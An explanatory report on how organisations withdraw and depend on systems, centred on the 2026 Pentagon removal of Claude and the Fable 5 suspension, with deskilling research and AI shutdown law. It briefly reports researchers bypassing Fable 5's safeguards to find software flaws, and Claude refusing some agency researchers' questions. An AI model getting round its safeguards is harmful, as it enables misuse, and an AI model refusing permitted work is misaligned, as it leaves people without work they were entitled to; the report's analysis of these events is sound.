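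Whether someone will pay for the work seems to matter at least as much as any of these. The American removals stalled for lack of money, the government attributes Horizon's survival to under-investment, and the Commonwealth Bank finished because it was willing to spend almost twice its budget.

| Case | Main cause | Time taken | Cost | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | Resistance, and later neglect | Months to cut off the author; nearly a million machines still infected after six years | No reliable total; includes a $72 million fraud | Blocked addresses, automatic updates and the replacement of old computers |
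| The DAO | Resistance | 33 days | About $50 million at stake, and a split network | New rules for the whole network |
| Horizon | Dependence on a product | 11 years from the court ruling to the planned end in 2030 | £492 million budgeted for replacement; over £1.5 billion in compensation for past harm | A new operator first, then existing commercial software |
| Huawei in the UK | Dependence on a product | More than seven years, if companies meet the 2027 deadline | Up to £2 billion, by the government's estimate | Gradual replacement with legal deadlines |
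| Huawei in the US | Dependence on a product | Almost five years to secure the full funding | About $4.98 billion | Public money for rival equipment |
| COBOL in Pennsylvania | Dependence on a product | 15 years, including a failed attempt | Nearly $170 million for the failed attempt, by the state's account | Software already sold to other states |
| COBOL at the Commonwealth Bank | Dependence on a product | Five years | More than A$1 billion | Replacement in stages, with a larger budget |

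## What happened when AI systems were withdrawn

In 2026, two US government orders took Claude models away from people who were using them. The Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using Claude and took more than seven. When the later order restricted two new Claude models, Anthropic cut off every customer the same day.

### The Pentagon's deadline

The first order arose from a dispute over safeguards. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. According to Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, the company thought such surveillance violated fundamental rights and today's models were too unreliable for such weapons. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) reports the Pentagon's reply that both categories have many grey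 areas and that it couldn't argue over individual cases with a private company. The Pentagon also said that the military has its own rules for using the tools it buys.

On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company six months to hand over its military work to another provider, according to Judson, Wingrove and Eastland in *Trump directs US government agencies to stop using Anthropic products*. He also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The next day, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, so the military had to give up Claude while using it in a war.

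Officials already knew how much they relied on Claude. In January, after American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked the defence software company Palantir whether Claude had been used in the raid. Anthropic called this a routine question, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, took it as a warning. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) quotes him asking what would happen if the software failed, or refused a request, during the next operation. The department had no alternative to Claude. This dependence was one of Michael's reasons for wanting a change, and also the main thing that made it difficult. Shortly before the order, another senior official predicted that disentangling Claude would be an "enormous pain", according to Fortune (2026).

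### What held Claude in place

Anthropic said in June 2024 that it was the first AI company to put its most advanced models on the government's classified networks. *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that by September 2025 Claude models were in some cases the only leading ones cleared for top secret work. That was still largely true when Hegseth set his deadline. ExecutiveGov reports that Claude was the only model running on the military's classified systems. Elon Musk's xAI had just agreed to supply its Grok model for them, but sources doubted that Grok could fully replace Claude. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT ran only on unclassified systems. An analyst whose computer could run only one model could not easily switch to another, even if their benchmark scores were close.

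Michael partly blamed the rivals for this. He said Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" while other AI companies were slower to send engineers to work alongside the department's staff.

Much of the embedding was in the Maven Smart System, a platform that Palantir runs for the Pentagon. Analysts use Maven to organise satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence, and to identify possible targets. In the second half of 2024, Palantir arranged to use Anthropic's models in Maven. By March 2026, the platform contained many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A source cited in a Reuters report in Military Times said that Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of its software.

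A source close to Palantir told Scientific American, in *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, that it was "simple to swap out the models". The rest of the work was slow because staff had to disconnect each integration separately, and the replacement needed security approval before it could be used on a classified system. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office on such a system takes months.

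Kahn also worried about the staff, who had used Claude for months and knew which of its answers to double-check. A new model makes different mistakes, and staff might miss them while looking for Claude's. Even an equally accurate replacement could therefore have been more dangerous for the first few weeks.

One contractor told Reuters that recertification could take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that it would take 12 to 18 months where a new system replaces an existing one. If he was right, the Pentagon could meet its deadline only by hurrying recertification or by doing without a replacement for a time. In some cases staff did go without one and went back to searching large data sets by hand with tools such as Excel.

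Many users also preferred Claude. One contractor called it the best model and said Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Developers didn't want to lose the agents they had built with it. As with GPT-4o, users' preference for one model gave them a reason to delay its removal, though most of these complaints were about work rather than attachment.

Some staff delayed because they thought the order would be temporary. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to move slowly, expecting Anthropic and the government to settle before the deadline. Waiting can make sense for one team. Suppose converting its workflows takes 10 units of work if it starts now and 14 if it rushes at the end. If the team sees a 40% chance that the government will drop the order first, waiting takes 0.6 × 14 = 8.4 units on average, so it waits. It would start now only if it thought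 that chance was below about 29%. But if most teams wait and the government keeps the order, they all have to rush at the same time and compete for the same engineers and security reviewers.

The Pentagon depended on a particular product, judging by the test of imagining a free and equal substitute. It could have dropped Claude almost immediately if another model had already been approved and running on the classified networks, with every workflow converted.

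### From "minimal" disruption to the end of use

In March, Michael predicted that the disruption would be "minimal". He told a defence conference that the department had already deployed OpenAI's models and that working with the different models was "very similar", MeriTalk reports. But that month the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, estimated that it would take more than a month just to start the transition from the Anthropic products in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

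The shortage of substitutes eased fairly quickly. Harris and Cho report that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems.

The six months ended on 27 August. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that "about 90% has transitioned" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago".

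On 5 October, the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. That was 220 days after the order and 39 days after the deadline. The BBC's report, which the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline republished, gives no official reason for the delay. A department spokesperson also confirmed to MeriTalk that the Pentagon had stopped using the products.

The BBC's sources contradict Michael's account of Maven. They included former defence officials and contractors who had worked closely with the Pentagon on AI. Several said the department was still using Claude the week before the announcement, including in Maven and in operations against Iran. Some Maven users may have moved off Claude while others hadn't, but nobody has confirmed this. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had a reason to report a quick exit. Some of the BBC's sources were anonymous, and the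 former officials among them may have known only part of what was happening.

The disagreement affects the explanation for the delay. Kahn told the BBC that Claude's deep integration into Maven made it hard to remove quickly. If Maven moved off Claude months before the rest, that integration can't have caused the missed deadline, and the last tenth of the work must have been slow for another reason. If the BBC's sources are right, Kahn's explanation fits the delay well.

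It is also not entirely clear that all use has ended. On 20 November, a CNBC interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces his answer: "Not for sort of war activities", nor for supply chain activities or anything Anthropic refuses to do. This answer is narrower than the October statement and leaves room for some other use.

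Saunders's estimate of 12 to 18 months was too long for the removal as a whole. The Pentagon may have sped up its approvals because of the order. Ending the use of Claude is also easier than replacing it everywhere, since a team that returns to Excel doesn't need a new AI system certified. The removal took 220 days, but some of the work of replacing Claude may have continued after that.

Michael's prediction of minimal disruption is harder to check. The missed deadline suggests he was too optimistic about the schedule, and staff described lost productivity in March. By September, he was saying the change had "been great", that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude, and that they found Grok much faster than both. None of these accounts measures how much work the department lost. An official who spoke to Vincent said 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace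 four hours on government systems. But this official complained mainly that the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform couldn't run agents or connect to email, which would be a handicap with any model.

### The court rulings

The government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged both designations. On 27 August, a federal judge in California ruled that one was invalid and was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority read the second law as covering a supplier without bad motives, while the dissenting judge thought that it, like the first, required malicious intent.

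The second ruling lets the Pentagon continue to exclude Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, as MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports. On 18 November, the government opposed the request, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

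The litigation gave staff another reason to expect a reversal, but it probably doesn't explain when the removal ended. Two weeks before the appeals court ruled, Michael had forecast that the removal would finish at the end of September.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted partners for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards.

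At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order that barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

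Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, although the order didn't require it to cut off Americans. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Anthropic had complete control over whether the models ran but much less over who used them, so it couldn't carry out the order without also cutting off American customers.

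The government cited national security, but Anthropic disagreed about the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic called the Amazon technique narrow and said that other public models could find the same flaws. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process for doing so.

Customers lost access to the new model wherever they used it. Amazon Web Services confirmed that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access in every region, according to The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why*, which cites Reuters. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) reports that sessions already running began to fail, while new requests went to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The State of AI is a small news site, and its article doesn't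 give the number of customers affected. Anthropic kept its other models available, so Opus 4.8 was an obvious replacement.

Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and most firms had been doing the same work with an older model the week before, so their fallback was unusually well tested. Firms that had already rebuilt something around Fable 5, or had agents halfway through a task, had the most to lose.

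Even these firms had some checking to do. National Law Review advised companies to check model names and routers, and to find every tool that might still send work to the restricted models, including internal agents and test systems. A company with foreign staff also had to consider whether those staff could reach a restricted model through a tool that somebody else had set up.

Mythos 5's users may have had a harder time finding a substitute, since Anthropic claims the model is better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Some of them also got it back sooner, because the government approved its return to a set of American organisations on 26 June, four days before it lifted the controls on both models.

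Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Anthropic had added a classifier, an automated filter that the company says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming, and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. As a result, the model was slightly less useful for some of its customers' work.

The suspension illustrates one half of Collingridge's dilemma. The government acted while Fable 5 could be removed with little disruption, because almost nobody relied on it yet. But it based its decision on three days' experience of the public model and a disputed report.

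### How the models behaved

Neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic reported that a model had interfered with its own removal. The models' behaviour mattered mainly as a reason for the orders. In the Pentagon's case, officials worried that Claude would refuse requests. The appeals court cited evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, a problem Anthropic later resolved, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). With Fable 5, officials worried that users could trick the model into complying with requests it would otherwise refuse.

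These removals are only weak evidence that Claude models accept removal in general, because the models had few opportunities to resist. Kahn described the Pentagon's Claude as more like a chatbot than an agent, and said it wasn't connected to weapons or anything else that could act in the real world. Some customers did run Fable 5 as an agent, but Anthropic stopped it on servers those agents didn't control.

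### Why one removal took so much longer

| | The Pentagon's removal of Claude | The suspension of Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time in use before the order | About 20 months on classified networks | Three days |
| Integration | Prompts, workflows and agents, in Maven and elsewhere | Customers had only begun to build it into their software |
| Approval for a replacement | Security review for classified systems | Usually none |
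| Substitutes on the day of the order | No other model running on classified networks | Opus 4.8, from the same supplier |
| Who could stop the system | The Pentagon and its contractors, one system at a time | Anthropic, for everyone at once |
| Time allowed | Six months | None |
| Time taken | 220 days, by the Pentagon's account | The same day |
| What followed | The exclusion stands while Anthropic seeks a rehearing | Access returned after 19 days |

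Control over the service affected how an AI system could be withdrawn. Fable 5 ran as a hosted service, so one company could end everyone's use without visiting customers. The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version that Anthropic had built for classified work. The government first argued in court that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, then abandoned the claim. If Anthropic couldn't alter the deployed model, it probably couldn't switch it off remotely either, and somebody had to remove it from each classified system.

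The people who gave the orders also stood to lose different amounts. Hegseth's own department relied on Claude and would bear much of the loss from a hasty removal, and it allowed itself six months. With Fable 5, most of the loss fell on Anthropic and its customers, and the government gave them no time.

Some of the difference in speed comes from these deadlines. A department with six months has little reason to finish in two, especially during a war, so the Pentagon might have removed Claude faster if it had accepted more disruption. The Pentagon's end date is also less certain, because outsiders must rely on its own statement that it stopped using Claude, whereas every customer could see that Fable 5 had stopped working.

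The two cases differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most. The table would look the same whether the Pentagon's delay was caused by certification alone, by integration alone, or only by the lack of another model on the classified networks. It is reasonable to think that all three contributed, because people involved in the removal described each as an obstacle, but we can't tell from their accounts how many of the 220 days each one added.

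Comparisons within the February order would be more informative. Trump told civilian agencies to stop using Claude immediately, so an agency that used it for unclassified work could be compared with a military office that used it for similar work on a classified network. If the civilian agency took nearly as long as the military office, certification would be a poor explanation for the delay. Comparing contractors could help show the effect of substitutes. Lockheed Martin expected minimal impact because it didn't depend on any single AI supplier, as Fortune (2026) reported in March. Its progress could be compared with that of a contractor that did equally sensitive work but had built everything on Claude.

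## Can work go on without AI?

When the Pentagon stopped using Claude, some of its staff went back to searching large data sets by hand. The Pentagon still had the data, programs such as Excel, and people who knew how to use them. The hospital could change its AI supplier, but it couldn't operate without AI because it no longer has its clerks or paper forms.

An organisation can lose the ability to work without AI in three ways. Its experts may get worse at work they no longer do, its newcomers may never learn that work, and its managers may get rid of the staff, manuals and equipment needed for that work. Experiments have found that newcomers can learn less when AI does the work for them. The evidence that experts lose skill is weaker and disputed, and the claim about managers rests mostly on reasoning.

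### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which considered industrial plants and aircraft that mostly run themselves. Designers automate such systems partly because they think human operators are unreliable. But they leave the operators whatever they couldn't automate, which often includes taking over when the automatic controls fail.

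Those operators no longer get any practice. Someone who controls a plant by hand every day can move it to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots in one direction and then the other. An experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner. He also takes over only when something has gone wrong, which is when the job is hardest.

Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people remember best what they use often. Operators also learn how a plant behaves mainly by controlling it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on skills their operators had gained from manual work, which later operators could not be expected to have. A hospital that has just installed an AI system could be in the same position. It can manage a failure while its former clerks still work elsewhere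 in the building, but it will become less able to as they leave.

Even a skilled operator needs to know the current situation. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process before taking control. When the system that tracks a hospital's patients stops at two in the morning, the clerk who takes over managing the beds has no time to prepare in this way.

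Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. At one plant, operators switched to manual control at night unless a manager was present. She added that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in. For the same reason, a very reliable AI system could leave its users less prepared for its loss than a mediocre one would.

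### Do experts lose their skills?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others.

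The study, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, compared only examinations done without AI. In the three months before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of about a fifth. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Something other than AI may have caused the fall in detection. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, largely because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the extra work could explain the result (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Budzyń and colleagues also had no record of how long doctors spent looking. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the doctors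 found about as many advanced adenomas as before, which is hard to explain if they had lost skill.

Lack of practice is an unlikely cause, because the doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI. On days with AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier rate, although that difference could be due to chance. A heavier workload or a change in the patients would affect days with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who were used to AI became less motivated and focused without it. If so, the loss is real but may be easier to reverse than a forgotten skill.

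A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often a doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
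|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement, but the difference between their first and last rates almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination. The AI had helped these doctors while they used it, but their skill without it had changed little.

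This study comes closer to testing removal than the Polish one, because the doctors gave up the tool. But the AI hadn't improved the experienced doctors' results, so they may never have relied on it. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors' results are also compatible with a fall of up to about five percentage points.

The two studies give little reason to assume that experts lose skill within a few months of using AI. They don't show what happens after ten years, or when experts stop doing the work altogether, as the hospital's clerks did. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

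### Do newcomers learn less?

The evidence about newcomers is stronger, because researchers can decide at random who gets AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a trial published by Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to write programs with a code library they had never used. Some, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the whole program. In a quiz without AI a few minutes later, the engineers who had used the assistant averaged 50%, and the others averaged 67%. Those with the assistant had finished the task about two minutes sooner, but that difference could have been chance.

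The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. That is worrying, because someone who takes over from a failed AI system will need to find its errors. Anthropic suggests that the engineers without AI learned more by making mistakes and fixing them. Seven engineers who asked the assistant only about concepts averaged 65%, compared with 39% for the four who left all the coding to it. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so better learners may have asked better questions. We also can't tell from the trial whether the gap would have lasted.

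*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports larger trials with 1,222 people in all. In one, participants worked through a set of fraction problems, then attempted three more without AI. Those who had used AI on the first set solved 57% of the last three, while the others solved 74%.

That comparison was unfair, though. The researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but people with AI could pass by copying its answers, even if they couldn't do fractions. So the researchers repeated the trial with a test before anyone received AI. Among the 585 people they analysed, the gap was smaller, 71% against 77%.

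People are unlikely to forget fractions in 15 minutes, but participants may have missed some useful practice or got used to quick answers. Their pay also didn't depend on getting the problems right, whereas a hospital clerk would have a much stronger reason to keep trying. People who had AI but said they hadn't used it solved 89% of the problems, more than the group that never had it, which again suggests that people who choose to rely on AI differ from those who don't.

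*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews other trials, some of which found gains. The table converts results reported in standard deviations into the position an average learner would reach in a group that started at the same level.

| Who took part | What the AI did | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 high-school maths students | Answered questions freely | Exam scores 17% lower |
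| Students in the same trial | Gave hints instead of solutions | No detectable loss |
| 120 students | Helped with coursework without limits | 11 points lower on a surprise test 45 days later |
| 211 people in a supervised test | Explained ideas or wrote text, as they chose | Higher, at about the 61st percentile; most of the gain lasted a week |
| 968 people practising empathic communication | Commented on their attempts | Higher, at about the 84th percentile |

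An earlier experiment, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), also found no loss. Beginners who had used AI to write code did about as well without it as other beginners, both immediately and a week later.

AI doesn't always harm learning. It mostly harms the learning of people who let it supply the answers, and it can help people learn when it explains something or comments on their own attempt. In the hospital, a trainee who drafts the rota before seeing the system's version would probably learn more than one who only approves it. But people tend to ask for help when it is easy to get. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that participants solving logic puzzles asked AI for more help when requests cost less, and that those who asked did worse once the AI was gone.

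These experiments cover minutes or weeks, whereas learning a job takes years. Fan cites a much larger data set of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could solve and did worse in supervised tests but better in unsupervised ones. This fits the experiments, although other things may have changed over the same period.

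Learning at work may also suffer in ways a quiz can't measure. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study, most junior programmers said they learned less deeply with AI. In 12 of 13 accounts, they had stopped asking senior colleagues how to code something but still asked them about business rules and design. Senior colleagues therefore still pass on some knowledge, which may be the kind that is hardest to find in a manual.

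AI researchers have paid little attention to deskilling. Chalkidis and Søgaard (*Brainrot*, 2026) searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found none about it. Most research on it comes from education and medicine, where researchers usually test individuals rather than whole organisations.

### What organisations throw away

An organisation can lose its ability to work by hand even if nobody's skill declines. Suppose a hospital has to process 60 drug orders an hour, and six clerks used to handle ten each. If all six come back but work a fifth more slowly, they can handle 48. If only two come back, they can handle 20 at their old speed. If the pharmacy's software no longer accepts orders typed by a person, the clerks can't handle any.

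Research on skill barely covers the last two cases, which would leave far more patients without their drugs. Fan cites early studies that found falls in junior hiring at firms that adopted AI. Such firms may have fewer experts in ten years, however well AI teaches the juniors they do hire. But nobody seems to have counted how many firms have deleted their manuals or closed the screens that staff once used. The Pentagon's return to Excel shows that some organisations keep these things without planning to.

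Organisations discard some things that would cost little to keep. A hospital can store paper forms for almost nothing and can require its pharmacy software to accept typed orders. Keeping six trained clerks costs far more, so their jobs are the most likely to be cut.

### Two outages

On 18 November 2025, many people couldn't open ChatGPT or Claude. Both services relied on Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites. A change to one of Cloudflare's databases had doubled the size of a file used to detect automated visitors, and the oversized file crashed Cloudflare's software. Engineers stopped the file from spreading and manually restored an older version. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and everything worked after nearly six.

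A person who kept Claude as a fallback for ChatGPT could have lost both at once. Suppliers that seem independent may share a network, a cloud company or a source of chips.

A month earlier, a fault at Amazon Web Services' data centres in Virginia took more than 14 hours to fix fully. Two automated processes had interfered with each other and left an important database service without a working internet address. The automation couldn't repair the mistake, so engineers repaired it by hand. Snapchat, some British banking apps and the AI search company Perplexity went down. Customers who kept copies of their databases in another region could still use those copies.

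Both companies recovered because they employed people who understood the automation well enough to override it, as Bainbridge would have advised. It is less clear how their customers coped, because the companies reported how long services were down but not how much work stopped or how much of it people did by hand. Most people can put off writing an email for six hours, so a short outage is a poor test of whether an office could manage without AI for a month, though it would severely test the hospital.

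### Why adoption doesn't measure dependence

In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 88% of organisations said they regularly used AI in at least one part of their business. Nearly two thirds had not yet begun to extend it across the whole organisation. Figures like these measure how widely firms use AI, but not what they would lose without it.

Suppose a firm uses AI to write 90% of its advertisements, and a bank uses it only to decide which payments to block as fraud. The firm uses AI more, but if the service failed, it could run last month's advertisements. The bank would have to delay payments or let fraud through. To estimate the bank's dependence, we would need to know how long the work can wait, who else could do it, and how quickly they could start.

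Records of what people ask AI to do also don't show whether those people could do the work without it. Fan describes an analysis of more than four million conversations with Claude, in which people worked together with the model about 57% of the time and handed the task over about 43% of the time. The records would look the same whether a programmer handed over a task she had done a hundred times, to save time, or one she had no idea how to do.

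### When losing a skill doesn't matter

People have always given up skills they no longer need, usually with good reason, because keeping up an old skill takes time away from more useful ones. Few office workers can do long division quickly, and nobody thinks they should practise it every week in case their calculators fail. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that research on earlier technologies mostly counts against the idea that they caused a general loss of ability.

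Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, reply that calculators are a special case. A calculator is very reliable, it replaces one narrow skill, and its mistakes usually do little harm. Language models are less reliable, and people use them for writing, reasoning and judgement, the same skills people need to notice when a model is wrong.

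The point about reliability will weaken as models improve. It matters more whether the work is critical and whether every replacement can fail at the same time. A broken calculator can usually be replaced with a working one, but a hosted model can fail for all its users at once. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that hospitals and other critical services may all buy the same systems.

| | Replacements fail one at a time | Replacements can all fail together |
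|---|---|---|
| The work can wait | Sums for a household budget: let the skill go | A newsletter written with a hosted model: let the skill go |
| The work can't wait | Electronic thermometers on a ward: keep spares | Drug orders placed by a hosted model: keep people in practice |

Only the last case requires people who can do the work by hand, and even then the hospital doesn't need its whole former staff. If a third of its drug orders are urgent, it needs enough trained people to handle 20 orders an hour and can leave the rest until the system returns. If the system might be gone for weeks, the hospital also needs a way to train more people.

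### Exercises without AI

The most useful missing measurement is how much of its essential work an organisation can do in a fixed time without AI. A hospital could choose a few night shifts at random and have staff assign beds and order drugs by hand. The AI system would keep running where staff couldn't see it, so that a supervisor could compare its orders with theirs and step in before a mistake reached a patient. Staff would also have to stop using their own chatbots, or the exercise would only test how well they could switch to another AI supplier.

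The hospital would record how many urgent orders staff completed on time, how many mistakes they made, and how long they took to start. The exercise should last a whole shift. In a single hour, staff might look worse than they are, because they would spend much of it finding out where the patients were, or better, because no backlog would have built up.

To tell whether AI caused a poor result, researchers would need a comparison. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines a "skilling effect" as the difference between how well people decide without AI after using it repeatedly and how well they would have decided if they had never used it. Suppose clerks get 90% of orders right before they start using AI, and 85% when they work without it a year later. Their accuracy has fallen by 5 percentage points, but if similar clerks who never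 had AI improved to 92% over the same year, the effect of AI is a loss of 7 points.

Repeating the exercise every year would help distinguish the three losses. If the same people do worse each time, they are losing skill. If experienced staff do well and new staff do badly, the hospital isn't training its new staff. If everyone is competent but half the orders go unprocessed, the hospital has too few people or no working way to send an order by hand.

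If hospitals that had used AI for five years still completed nearly all their urgent orders without it, that would be strong evidence against the view that dependence makes such systems too disruptive to remove. If they completed only half, managers would know roughly how much backup capacity they need and could start training people before an outage or a court order forced them to.

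## What each difficulty asks of law and engineering

The European Union's AI Act will require systems that triage emergency patients to have a stop control, but it doesn't require hospitals to practise working without them. Other laws written for AI also emphasize stopping the system. The rules that help customers leave a supplier mostly come from cloud computing and banking regulation, and it isn't always clear whether they apply to AI.

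### The power to stop in the EU

The stop control comes from Article 14 of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*, as amended to July 2026). The article applies to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes emergency triage. Developers must design these systems so that human overseers can understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, and override or reverse its output. Overseers must also be able to halt the system "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. A triage system that erased its queue of forty waiting patients when it stopped would not have stopped safely.

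Article 14 also deals with dependence, though only a little. Overseers must be able to decide not to use the system in any particular situation, and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. But a design rule can't supply the clerks the hospital would need to work without the system.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that amendments known as the Digital Omnibus had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Either date could therefore apply to a triage system.

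The European Commission has a separate power over general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and underlie many products. Under *Article 93*, it may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. It may discuss the problem with the provider first. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case.

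The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for failing to comply with a "request". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes restriction, withdrawal and recall as the most extreme measures available. The power took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*.

In the removal rule, both articles raise p, the chance that an attempt to stop a system succeeds. Article 93 doesn't explicitly require the Commission to find out who a withdrawal would harm, although officials could consider this when deciding whether a measure is "necessary and appropriate".

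### What became of California's full shutdown

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers, before training a large AI model, to have the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown". This meant stopping the training, the model itself, and every copy or modified version that the developer controlled. The bill, listed in AGORA's archive of AI legislation as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covers models that take more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million of computing to train. Developers would also have had to describe in advance the conditions under which they would carry out a shutdown.

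Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to cut off customers who were training or running models. If a developer couldn't or wouldn't stop its model, the company that owned the machines might still have been able to.

The bill also took account of D, the loss to those who depend on a system. A developer carrying out a full shutdown had to consider, "as appropriate", whether the shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. This was sensible but hard to do well, because a hospital might buy its triage software from one company, which rents a model through another, and the model's developer may not know that the hospital exists. Even if the developer did consider the hospital's loss, the hospital would still need a fallback to reduce it.

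Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quotes his message, in which he agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe but objected that the bill wasn't based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. While considering a successor, Senate Bill 53, the committee proposed that developers disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, and noted that this would not require them to keep that ability.

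California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 without a shutdown requirement. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists what large developers must publish about their safety practices, and even the proposed disclosure isn't on the list. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts as such an incident only if it kills or injures somebody. The reports could help officials estimate H, the monthly harm of keeping a system, but they don't give anyone a better way to stop it.

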